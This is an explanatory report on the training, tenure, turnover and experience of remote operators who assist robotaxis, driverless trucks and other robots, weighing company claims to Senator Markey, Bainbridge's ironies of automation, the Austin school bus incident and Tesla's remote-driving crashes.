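# Training, tenure and turnover of remote robot operators, and whether they gain enough experience to take over well

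## What remote operators do and how their experience is measured

A remote operator helps or controls a robot or vehicle from another place. Companies that run robotaxis, driverless trucks, delivery robots, shop robots and humanoids employ them because the machines' software still cannot resolve some situations alone, such as a lane half closed by oddly placed cones. The staffs are small relative to the fleets. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

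How skilled remote operators become depends partly on how long they stay in the job and what situations they encounter, but there is little public information on either. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent fourteen questions about remote operators to seven developers of self-driving vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied in writing, as did May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The first finding in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* is that all seven declined to disclose how often their operators intervene. None of the letters includes a figure for staff turnover, but Markey had not asked for one.

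### One request from start to finish

In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a robotaxi approaches a construction site and its software cannot determine which lane the cones close. Companies handle this slightly differently. Motional's vehicle stops safely and sends a description of the scene and a proposed plan for a person to approve. Waymo's software sends a question, but it keeps control of the car and continues working on the problem while it waits.

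The request then enters a queue. Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, designed an interface for this kind of work and tested it with 14 experienced operators. In the control centre they envisage, software rates each request by urgency, vehicle type and similar features, then matches it with the next free operator suited to it. Real centres follow roughly this pattern. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests but cannot connect to a car at will, because internal software assigns the requests. Waymo's software passes a request only to someone certified for that kind of request, meaning they have passed the company's own test for it.

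A takeover is the step from not attending to a robot to understanding its situation and acting on it. It begins when the operator receives a notification. At Waymo, the operator then sees live video from the car's exterior cameras, which can be rewound, and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car's sensors have detected. Tener and Lanir note that the operator usually enters the session without context and may not know what led the vehicle into its present position. A driver in the car would have more context, such as the warning signs passed on the way in.

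The operator then answers the request, which for the cones may only mean naming the closed lane. The operator can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path for it to follow. The software checks the answer against what the car's sensors currently detect and can delay or reject it, though Markey's office disputes how reliable this safeguard is. Once the car proceeds, the operator returns to what Waymo's letter calls the "work assignment pool", and the next request may come from any other car.

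Waymo says its operators answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. Signal delay accounts for little of that time. The company reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, so a round trip would take about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds if the delay is the same each way. Most of the rest is spent assigning the request to an operator, reading it and deciding how to answer.

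An operator's usual help does not resolve every request. A flat tyre, for example, needs a field team however well the operator understands the problem. If a problem remains unresolved, Motional leaves the vehicle stopped in a safe state and may send staff to it. Tesla permits its operators to drive the car themselves at very low speed when every other option has failed.

### Kinds of remote work

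The cone question is a case of remote assistance, in which the operator answers a question or proposes a path while the software keeps control of the vehicle's motion. The operator needs to quickly interpret a scene on a screen and know the road rules where the vehicle is, but needs little steering skill. It also helps to know what the software can do with a given answer.

In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes and accelerates a road vehicle from a distance. Tesla allows this as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour. Tener and Lanir say the task is difficult because the operator cannot feel the forces on the vehicle, has trouble judging speed, depth and gradient, may not hear the surroundings, and sees everything after a delay as the video crosses the network. Years of ordinary driving probably help an operator anticipate other road users but help much less with these problems.

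*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by where the vehicle's software uses the operator's input. Driving software senses the surroundings, plans a movement and then acts through the steering, throttle and brakes. The work is remote assistance if the input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and remote driving if it goes straight to the controls. The distinction does not depend on the operator's equipment. In one of the paper's examples, the software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and an operator with a steering wheel and pedals "drives" over it. This is remote assistance if the vehicle uses the input only as information that the way is clear and does the driving itself.

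Operators of robots with arms need different skills. In direct teleoperation, a person moves a robot's body or arms from a distance, using joysticks, a headset or a similar device. Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*, which draws on reporting by Rest of World, describes robots made by the Tokyo company Telexistence that work in the back rooms of more than 300 shops. When a robot dropped a can, a worker would put on a virtual-reality headset and use joysticks to help recover it. This takes hand-eye coordination through a camera and the ability to judge distance and grip without touch.

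Such drops are occasional. The rest of the time, operators monitor continuously. Astro Robotics employees in Manila watch the shop robots around the clock and must notice faults without being alerted by a request for help. Waymo says its operators do not monitor this way and instead wait for requests. Shi and colleagues do not treat monitoring as a separate type of remote operation, because they argue that a person can only monitor well with a defined purpose, so monitoring is part of whichever task it serves. That seems right for vehicles, but for workers who spend most of a shift watching robots that do not need help, it would hide the fact that monitoring is most of their work.

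Data collection uses many of the same movements as direct teleoperation, but its main purpose is to record examples from which the robot's software can learn. Operators need to do an ordinary chore cleanly and consistently, many times over. With 1X's humanoid robot NEO, the same work can serve both purposes. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes people in headsets who control the robot in customers' homes at scheduled times, doing chores such as loading the dishwasher while also giving 1X real-world examples to learn from. It is unclear how much of the housework these operators will do. 1X plans deliveries by December 2026 but has not specified which tasks will need a person, according to OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*.

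There is no standard vocabulary for remote operation. Shi and colleagues found that the literature uses the same term for different tasks and different terms for the same task. "Remote management", for instance, covers driving and assistance in a United Nations discussion document, but only activities unrelated to driving in an academic survey. "Teleoperator" means the machine in robotics but the person in road-vehicle research. Work on ground robots has its own labels. *Tele-Traversability* (2026) distinguishes direct, safeguarded and shared-control teleoperation from supervised autonomy, and treats them as points along a continuum.

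Some companies use their own terms for these workers. Zoox has "TeleGuidance tacticians". Motional says in its letter that it does not use remote assistance operators, but it also describes "Remote Vehicle Assistance" agents who approve its vehicles' plans.

Some of the disagreement is about responsibility. Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that companies use softer words to put off the question of accountability. Regulators have set their own terms. Germany's rules for remote driving, in force since December 2025, are separate from those for the "technical supervisor", who gives what Shi and colleagues call remote assistance. California, which updated its autonomous-vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026 according to the California State Assembly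 (2026), also defines remote assistants and remote drivers separately. But the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* also has a wider term, "remote operations support", which includes customer support and dispatching, so a person could work in remote operations support for years without ever having to interpret a traffic scene.

### Tenure, turnover and exposure

So a year as a remote operator can mean very different things, and it takes more than one measure to describe it.

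Tenure is the time a person has spent so far in the operator job, not counting earlier experience. Aurora, for example, has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who hold commercial driving licences, as remote assistance specialists. They start the job with no tenure but a good deal of road experience.

The turnover rate of a workforce is the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average number employed, so a centre that averages 100 operators and loses 40 in a year has a rate of 40%. If the headcount and the rate hold steady, the average length of a completed stay is one divided by the rate, here 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 years.

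That average can mislead. Suppose that 10 of the 100 posts change hands four times a year while the other 90 people never leave. The rate is again 40%, but nine in ten operators are veterans. If a centre instead doubles its staff within a year and loses nobody, its turnover is zero, but half its people have been there for less than a year. A low turnover rate at a fast-growing robotaxi firm would therefore be a poor measure of how experienced its operators are.

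Exposure is the number and variety of interventions that one operator has personally handled. An intervention is one occasion on which the operator gives input, whether advice or control. Exposure excludes training on simulated or replayed events and requests that the software resolves before an operator answers. Waymo told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of requests this way, so counting requests would greatly overstate its operators' exposure.

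Two invented operators illustrate how poorly tenure can measure exposure. Rosa is certified for two kinds of request: checking whether a cabin is empty and clean, and confirming lane closures. Daniel works in a small team that handles all kinds of request, including those involving flooded streets, police hand signals, stalled lorries and collisions.

| | Rosa | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Tenure | 3 years | 6 months |
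| Shifts worked | 660 | 110 |
| Interventions per shift | 60 | 12 |
| Interventions in all | 39,600 | 1,320 |
| Kinds of request handled | 2 | 22 |

Rosa has six times Daniel's tenure and thirty times his interventions. Daniel has dealt with hand signals and blocked streets, which would help him if a car stopped in front of a firefighter gesturing beside a hose laid across the street. Rosa has never had to interpret a scene like that. She would almost certainly handle the cones faster than Daniel, though, and probably more accurately. Daniel's experience is also less even than the table suggests. He has handled an average of 60 requests of each kind, but collisions are rare and he may have dealt with only one. A useful record of experience would count each kind of request separately, because the total alone favours Rosa in every comparison.

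The contrast is deliberately extreme, and real firms may soften it by moving people from routine to varied work as they gain seniority. Waymo reserves collisions and dealings with the police for an Event Response Team of its most senior agents. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes the kind of incident this team handles. A police officer at the scene took about 30 seconds to get into a Waymo car, then nearly a minute, in communication with the company, to disengage the automated driving and move the car to a nearby garage. Long tenure at Waymo therefore probably does give some people wider experience, but it does not do so for an operator who stays on cabin checks.

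### Takeover expertise

Tenure and exposure are supposed to build takeover expertise, which here means the ability to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly and correctly, choose a sound action, and know when to refuse or pass the case to someone else.

When a car stops behind a police vehicle standing across its lane, the remote operator has to judge whether an officer has closed the road or someone has parked badly. Tener and Lanir treat a police roadblock and a static obstacle as separate scenarios, but the two can look much the same to an operator who has just opened the video. Their interface design offers ready-made commands such as "Bypass from Left", which take far less time than steering. Choosing the right command is harder, and a fast operator who misreads the scene will still send the wrong one.

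Refusing is a separate skill, especially when the vehicle sends a finished plan and approving it is the quickest response. Sometimes operators should pass the case to someone else because the picture is too poor or the problem is outside their training. Waymo instructs its operators to escalate if the connection develops significant delay, and Motional keeps supervisors on site whom agents can ask for help.

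The companies' performance measures capture only part of this. Waymo scores agents on correctness and handling time. Motional's metrics include successful completion and the time to connect and resolve a request. Tesla audits random cases to check whether the operator took the right action. If most requests are routine, as they are for Rosa, averages and random samples will mostly reflect routine cases. She could have excellent scores on all these measures, and her employer still wouldn't know how she handles a kind of scene she has never seen.

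## Four views on whether operators are experienced enough

All seven companies that replied to Senator Markey vouched for their remote operators, but none of the replies includes an error rate. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, called that company's specialists "well-qualified and trained to Aurora's high standards". Without error rates, people base their arguments about operators' experience mostly on the design of the systems and on what happened with older kinds of automation. Some hold that certification is enough. Others hold that the vehicle's own checks make operator skill matter little for safety, that operators cannot get the practice they need, or that the relevant experience builds up in the software.

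### Certification for narrow tasks

Waymo, Motional and Tesla argue that an operator doesn't have to be good at everything. If people answer only the kinds of request they are certified for, and senior staff take whatever is too hard or too unusual, nobody does work they haven't shown they can do. On this view, it matters little whether the person confirming a lane closure has been in the job for three months or three years.

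Waymo has the most complete version. Agents can open only the tools they have passed a test to use, and they cannot get into the system that enforces this. Waymo told Markey in a letter that a mistake brings "instant decertification" until the agent completes remedial training. The Event Response Team is the senior tier. Waymo says the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025, spent several days at one of the centres and confirmed that Waymo follows the industry's best practice. That is better evidence than a company's word alone, but an audit of procedures can't establish how often agents answer correctly.

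Motional and Tesla have simpler arrangements. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days and keeps supervisors on site for difficult cases. Tesla's operators need a team lead's sign-off before they handle live requests, and the company takes them off live work for coaching if an audit finds a gap in their knowledge.

Koopman, a critic of the industry, gives this view some support. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, he distinguishes people who answer a specific question, such as what colour a traffic light is, from people who respond to incidents and may need to solve open-ended problems. He accepts that one person need not be qualified for every role, as long as the company has a good system for sorting and assigning the work.

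The arrangement looks weakest in how it sorts cases, because the sorting starts with a vehicle that has already met something it cannot resolve. If a car's software misclassifies a fire hose as debris, it may send a routine question about an obstacle, and an operator who has passed only the obstacle test will be looking at a fire scene. The operator can pass the case to someone senior, but only after recognising that it isn't routine. Narrow questions are not always easy, either. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant wrongly answered "no" when asked whether it was a school bus with active signals.

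### The vehicle checks the advice

Aurora and Zoox put more weight on the software's check of each answer. They say that the vehicle will not act on dangerous advice and can stop safely if advice is late or missing. On this view, an operator's mistake delays the vehicle and may require a visit from the field team, but it doesn't cause a crash. Experience would then affect how well the service runs but have little effect on safety.

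Interiano wrote that if no specialist answers a truck's request, "the safety of the truck should not be affected", because the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox said in its reply that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the operator's picture was out of date. Nuro and May Mobility describe similar checks.

Supporters of this view often compare the work to other jobs. Aurora likens its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers, and the newsletter Changing Lanes describes Waymo's system as closer to air traffic control than to remote driving. Air traffic control is an odd comparison to use in support of this view, because controllers train for a long time and their mistakes can kill people, even though they never touch an aircraft's controls.

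The companies can also cite a 2023 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of developers, under which remote assistance cannot include safety-critical functions such as the moment-to-moment task of driving. Aurora says it led the push for these definitions. Koopman rejects the conclusion that operators therefore have no safety role, arguing that deciding what an object is, or whether a light is red, is part of driving. He adds that there is no reason to ask an operator a question unless the answer can change what the vehicle does, and if it can, the operator plays a part in the vehicle's safety.

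That seems right, but Aurora and Zoox could accept it and still claim that their vehicles catch the dangerous mistakes. That claim is more plausible for some mistakes than for others. A car can detect a cyclist in a proposed path whatever the operator thinks. It is much less able to check an operator's answer about what a flashing light means, because it sent the question when its own reading of the light was uncertain.

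The claim that a vehicle can always stop safely depends on what counts as a safe state, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says he has pushed for four years to set a minimum standard for that concept, and he distinguishes a vehicle that reaches such a state while it waits for help from one that simply pauses. He was writing about the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. Waymo told the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area that day. The cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in a blackout they may request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to cross. Tesla (2026), summarising Waymo's account to the same regulator, said that the requests exceeded what the available staff could answer, which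 led to long delays and congestion. The shortage of operators disrupted traffic even though the cars could stop, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the operators answered badly.

### Holding both views at once

Waymo relies on certification and also says its software can reject advice. Motional and Tesla likewise describe both trained people and limits enforced by the vehicle. Training and vehicle limits are compatible if each is a separate layer of protection. For example, if operators gave a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000 and the vehicle failed to catch one in 100 of those answers, one request in 100,000 would lead to a dangerous movement.

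These invented figures apply only if the two failures are unrelated. In practice, the software and the person may both misread the same unclear scene. If the vehicle misses half of the dangerous answers in such scenes, one request in 2,000 leads to a dangerous movement, fifty times the earlier rate.

The two claims conflict in their strongest forms. If the vehicle catches every dangerous answer, certification only makes the service faster and smoother. Certification can be necessary for safety only if the vehicle misses some of those answers. A company can't fairly defend its staff by pointing to the vehicle and also defend the vehicle by pointing to its staff. Koopman's better test is whether the robotaxi and the remote assistant are acceptably safe in combination.

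### Unproven qualifications and too little practice

The critics are often lumped together, but they make different complaints.

Markey mainly objects that companies conceal how often operators intervene, that standards vary, and that about half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines on local driving licences. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, he also criticised the use of lower-paid labour abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). In a letter asking the federal road safety regulator to investigate, Markey (2026) conceded that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He complains that nobody outside the companies can tell whether the operators are good enough.

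In a letter to the US transport secretary, Representative Earl "Buddy" Carter (2026) warned that foreign operators may not understand English, American road signs or traffic laws, and that they are beyond the reach of American courts. He also raised passengers' privacy and the operators' allegiance. In a reply to Markey dated a day later, Waymo said that it requires upper-intermediate English and trains its overseas agents on local road rules, which answers part of Carter's concern. The one crash he cites involved a commercial driver on a Californian freeway, not a remote operator. He doesn't discuss operators' practice or experience in the job.

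Koopman is more concerned with incentives. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he argues that operators make life-and-death decisions while the industry treats them as having no responsibility for safety, so companies have little reason to pay for skill. He expects competition to push companies towards the cheapest labour that regulation allows. He imagines a teenager abroad with no driving licence and one day of training who tells a robotaxi to proceed, and it kills a pedestrian. Every company that replied to Markey claims much higher standards, but Koopman is predicting what will happen once fleets grow. He wants states to require driving licences, training records and periodic skill tests. Even so, in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability* he says he cannot imagine putting today's vehicles on the road without remote operators.

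Tesla agrees with the critics on one point, arguing in its filing to the California regulator that operators based in the United States have better "familiarity with local driving rules and customs", among other advantages. It argued this directly after describing Waymo's trouble in the blackout. Tesla has a commercial reason to make the argument, because all of its own operators work in the United States and a rule against foreign operators would burden Waymo but not Tesla. In the same filing, Tesla opposed two of Waymo's proposals, one of which would have stopped companies from marketing driver-assistance services as "robotaxi". Tesla also noted that its own cars completed every ride during the blackout, but Electrek points out that those cars had human drivers.

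Tesla may be right despite its interest in the matter, and knowing local rules must help with some requests. But the company offered no comparison of error rates for assistants in the US and abroad, and the assistant who misjudged the school bus was in Michigan.

#### Bainbridge's argument

The idea that automation itself prevents operators from becoming skilled is much older. *Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people, which often means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

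She argues that this arrangement deprives operators of the practice they need to take over. Physical skills fade without use. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with few corrections, but one who has only watched for a long time may overshoot back and forth as a beginner does. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. It also develops only through use and feedback on whether an action worked, so people retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators need a sense of what the plant is currently doing, and those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get it. The call to take over tends to come when something is wrong and the work demands more skill than usual.

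Bainbridge noticed that many people then watching automated plants had once run them by hand, and were using skills their successors would never have the chance to learn. The first remote operators may be in a similar position, since Aurora has retrained commercial drivers and Tesla prefers people with ride-hailing or other in-vehicle experience. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about people who use AI agents and may never build the expertise to take over from them. Its evidence is about users of AI tools, so it supports Bainbridge's mechanism but does not show that it affects remote operators.

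Bainbridge also qualified her argument. She thought a machine should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, which is close to Aurora's position on a truck that can pull over. She also accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience from their ordinary work. A robotaxi operator who answers requests all day gets that experience with routine requests, so her argument applies mainly to rare ones. It applies more fully to the workers in Manila who watch shop robots for long stretches. She cited research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.

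Simulators only partly solve the problem. They let people practice handling rare events, but they cannot include faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Waymo's simulations replay real events, which should prepare agents well for problems that a car has already encountered.

None of these critics gives a turnover figure, and Bainbridge doesn't argue from turnover, but it strengthens the case that operators are inexperienced. Suppose a fleet has a certain kind of trouble 150 times a year, and the cases are divided evenly among 300 operators. Each operator then sees one every two years on average. If the cases arrive at random and every operator stays for exactly one year, about 60% will leave without having handled one, and most of the rest will have handled only one.

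A defender of certification could reasonably reply that if the company sends all 150 cases to a senior team of 30, each member handles five a year. But the other 270 operators then get no practice, and the company would normally recruit the next senior team from that group.

### Experience that builds up in the software

An operator who works out how to get a car past an odd junction takes that knowledge with them when they leave the job. But if the company records the answer along with what the car's sensors detected, it can train the software on the example and send the improvement to every vehicle. The more often this works, the fewer requests reach operators. On this view, it matters less whether any one operator becomes experienced, because the software improves across the fleet and the operator's job is temporary.

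Motional comes closest to saying that the remote operator's job will disappear. It told Markey that path plans, once people have reviewed them, can become "high-confidence training data" meant to reduce the need for help and to spread what it learns across the fleet. It also reports that the share of remote interactions involving unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6%. Waymo says that software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile and that its staffing will change accordingly. Neither company predicts the end of the job, which is an inference from the trends they report.

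That may be a poor inference, because if requests per mile fall by half while a fleet's mileage triples, total requests rise by 50%. Koopman also thinks that remote assistants are "here to stay", because he believes there are too many changes of context to train a vehicle for them all. He defines an edge case as anything that the vehicle's training has not covered well enough, however ordinary it looks to a person. A stop sign is familiar, for example, but it calls for different behaviour on a street corner, on a pole in a road worker's hand and on the side of a school bus.

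The software also learns from operators' current answers. If inexperienced operators misjudge a kind of scene in the same way, their mistakes could enter the training data. Motional's review should catch some of these mistakes, but only if the reviewers can recognize them. So even a company that expects to rely less on operators in the future has a reason to want skilled ones now.

Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training because their operators get so little practice. As software learns to handle cones and parked vans, the requests that still reach remote operators will be rarer and stranger.

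### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement could be settled by measurement. Five questions matter most.

1. Do operators' mistakes reach the world? If vehicles stop nearly all of them, Aurora and Zoox are right that experience has little to do with safety. The school bus case establishes that a mistake can get through, but not how often.
2. What does training give? The case for certification requires that people who pass a test also do well on live requests, including ones that differ somewhat from the examples in the test.
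3. How long do people stay? A centre can probably replace staff on routine requests without much loss. A senior team is harder to maintain, because it depends on enough people staying long enough to become senior.
4. What do operators encounter? A total number of interventions is of little use without the kinds, since Bainbridge's argument may fail for lane closures and hold for collisions at the same centre.
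5. How much practice does the work need? In the example of the 30-person team, five cases a year would be ample if people learn to handle them after two or three. If it takes fifty, a member of that team would need ten years.

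## Whether the robot catches an operator's mistake

All seven companies claim that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, but they make different promises in their letters. Nuro makes the broadest one, saying its software will override any input that could create a safety risk. Waymo's most specific promise covers only path suggestions, which it says its software will refuse if they are unsafe. It says it confirms this in every software release cycle. Tesla lists conditions for remote commands, such as a good connection and the vehicle being stopped before direct control begins, but its letter doesn't describe software that checks whether a command is sensible.

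### What the software can check

A vehicle can catch a mistake only if it has information that conflicts with what the operator sent. For example, if a proposed path would cut across a cyclist, the software can detect the conflict by comparing the path with what the sensors measure. Waymo pointed Markey to a video of roughly this situation, in which its car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking a suggested route.

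This check depends on how well the robot detects obstacles. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Tesla turned into a car park in Dallas at 5 mph and hit a thin metal chain across the entrance, and that another Tesla had done the same in Austin eight months earlier. Neither account mentions a remote operator, but software that misses a chain would have no basis for rejecting an operator's path across it.

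Mistakes about what something is, or which rule applies, are harder to catch. For example, driving past a stopped school bus is illegal because a child may be about to step out, but obstacle sensors will not detect a problem if the road beside the bus is clear.

Some requests are also for a person to lift a restriction. May Mobility's agents can approve driving choices that take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The software still checks the choice and can reject it, but not for breaking the restriction the agent was asked to lift.

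### The school bus in Austin

In one investigated case, a driverless car did not catch a remote operator's wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described the case in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. A Waymo car with nobody inside came from the opposite direction on the undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it.

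The Waymo car sent its remote operators the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

The software had therefore been right to stop, and it passed illegally because of the operator's answer.

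The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no. The question combines two judgements, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so we can't tell from the answer which one the agent got wrong. The video may have been poor, or the passing cars may have made the bus look inactive. Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The licence seems unlikely to matter, because the Waymo staff who work on local licences are in the Philippines and this agent was in Michigan. Delay is also a weak explanation, because the stop arms were out before the car sent its question and still out when it drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown them.

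No public source describes the agent's training, certification or time in the job, so the case is not evidence that inexperience causes such mistakes or that experience prevents them.

The preliminary account dates from 3 March 2026, and the NTSB does not appear to have published anything further by late November. The agency opened the investigation in January, when CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said it would probably take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects 12 to 24 months. The investigation also covers an incident on 14 January in which a robotaxi passed a bus on a special-needs route, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the agency is looking into another pass on 25 March. It is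 unclear whether a remote operator had any part in either.

Waymo's cars have also passed school buses many other times. The road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating in October 2025 after a case in Atlanta, described in its summary *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall in December. CBS News reported that Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin by the time the NTSB stepped in. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*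 (2026). The query is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March and its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do.

It is unknown how many of these passes followed a remote operator's answer. Even if none of the others did, the passes weaken the case for the on-board check, because the software that would have to reject a wrong answer about a school bus is the same software that has repeatedly driven past school buses.

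#### How much weight to give an answer

A car can weigh an operator's answer against its own estimate instead of treating the answer as final. How much weight the answer should get depends on how reliable the operators are. Suppose the software puts the chance of a loading school bus at 70% in each of 1,000 scenes, and that estimate is accurate. Operators who are wrong once in 100 will answer "No" to 7 of the 700 real buses and to 297 of the 300 other scenes, so 7 of their 304 "No" answers, or about 2.3%, will be wrong. If operators are wrong once in ten, 70 of their 340 "No" answers, or about 21%, will be wrong.

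The numbers are invented, but they show that a filter of this kind can't fully replace skilled operators. When operators are good, it makes sense for the software to accept a "No" that contradicts its own estimate, but it will then accept their rare mistakes too. It should often ignore the answers of poor operators, which leaves little point in asking them.

Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a "No" releases the car. If each agent is wrong once in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, about one double "No" in 4,200 would be wrong. The error rate would be higher if both agents were looking at the same blurred video, because they would be more likely to make the same mistake. The extra delay seems acceptable near a school bus, where a mistaken "Yes" only keeps the car waiting.

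### Crashes under remote control

By October 2026, Tesla had reported to NHTSA five crashes in which a remote operator was driving the car (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*). The details below come from Electrek and, for the two August crashes, UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*.

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed |
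|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump hidden on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph |

A reposted news article, *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, says that the safety monitor in the car suffered minor injuries in the July 2025 crash. Tesla reported no injuries in the other crashes.

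An on-board check ought to catch objects like these, apart from the stump. Either Tesla's software did not check the operator's steering against them or the check failed. There may be a reason to leave such a check weak. If the software could block any movement it classified as unsafe, a stuck car might stay stuck. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found that in four of the five cases the car had already stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took control.

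Crash reports cover only collisions, so the pattern Electrek emphasizes, that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision, doesn't show how often interventions fail. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take control. Five crashes would be alarming in 100 takeovers but might be respectable in 10,000, given that the manoeuvres are awkward and the spaces tight. As with the agent in Michigan, there is no public information on how long these operators had been in the job.

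Motorhead, a blog critical of Tesla, also searched more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 and found none in which a remote operator was driving. This is expected, because neither company allows remote driving on the road. The search doesn't show whether operators gave bad advice, and a crash database would miss much of that anyway. For example, the Austin car broke the law on a remote operator's advice but didn't hit anything.

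Markey had asked the companies about crashes and near misses to which remote assistance contributed. Only Motional answered directly, saying it has had none. That is some evidence of safe remote assistance, although Markey's office notes that Motional's vehicles typically run with a person on board to supervise, who might step in before a remote agent's mistake had any effect. Aurora repeated that its specialists only give advice. May Mobility and Zoox referred to their crash reports, and Nuro said it had driven over 1.7 million autonomous miles without an at-fault incident. Waymo withheld the information as confidential, five weeks after the school bus incident. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter, although two of its five crashes had already happened.

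A remote operator can appear in an account of an accident without having contributed to the accident. An agent in Novi became involved only after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica. The agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### How much authority the operator has

The designs differ in how directly an operator's input becomes movement, and in what might stop a bad one.

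| Operator's authority | Effect of the input | What can limit a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | Changes how the software interprets the scene | The software's own reading, which may be uncertain |
| Proposing or approving a path | The software drives the path | Detection of obstacles, but less easily of broken rules |
| Waymo's recovery tool | Moves a stopped car a short way forward | 2 mph limit and fixed steering angles |
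| Tesla's direct control | Steers, brakes and accelerates | 10 mph limit and a standing start |
| Direct teleoperation of a robot | Moves its body or arms | Whatever limits on speed and force the maker sets |

Waymo built its tool for a car stranded in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. Only specially trained members of its senior US team may use it, and as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. So it has caused no accidents, but no agent has practised with it in live traffic.

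Speed limits like these reduce the damage from an operator's mistake but don't make the operator more accurate. A car at 10 mph has about a twelfth of the energy of the same car at 35 mph, which helps explain why Tesla's five crashes caused mostly property damage. An operator with less control over the vehicle can still make a more dangerous mistake. The agent in Michigan couldn't control steering or speed, but answered "No", and the car resumed ordinary driving on a road with a 35 mph limit, past a bus that was loading children.

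Whether a delivery robot or humanoid catches an operator's mistake depends largely on whether the operator is advising its software or moving it directly. Under direct teleoperation, an operator who misjudges the distance to a shelf may push the robot's arm into it. A small delivery robot carries less energy than a car, but it shares the pavement with pedestrians, and a humanoid in a kitchen works within reach of people and glassware. Makers can limit a robot's speed and force, or have software stop it before it hits an obstacle, but these measures wouldn't detect that the operator had picked up the wrong bottle.

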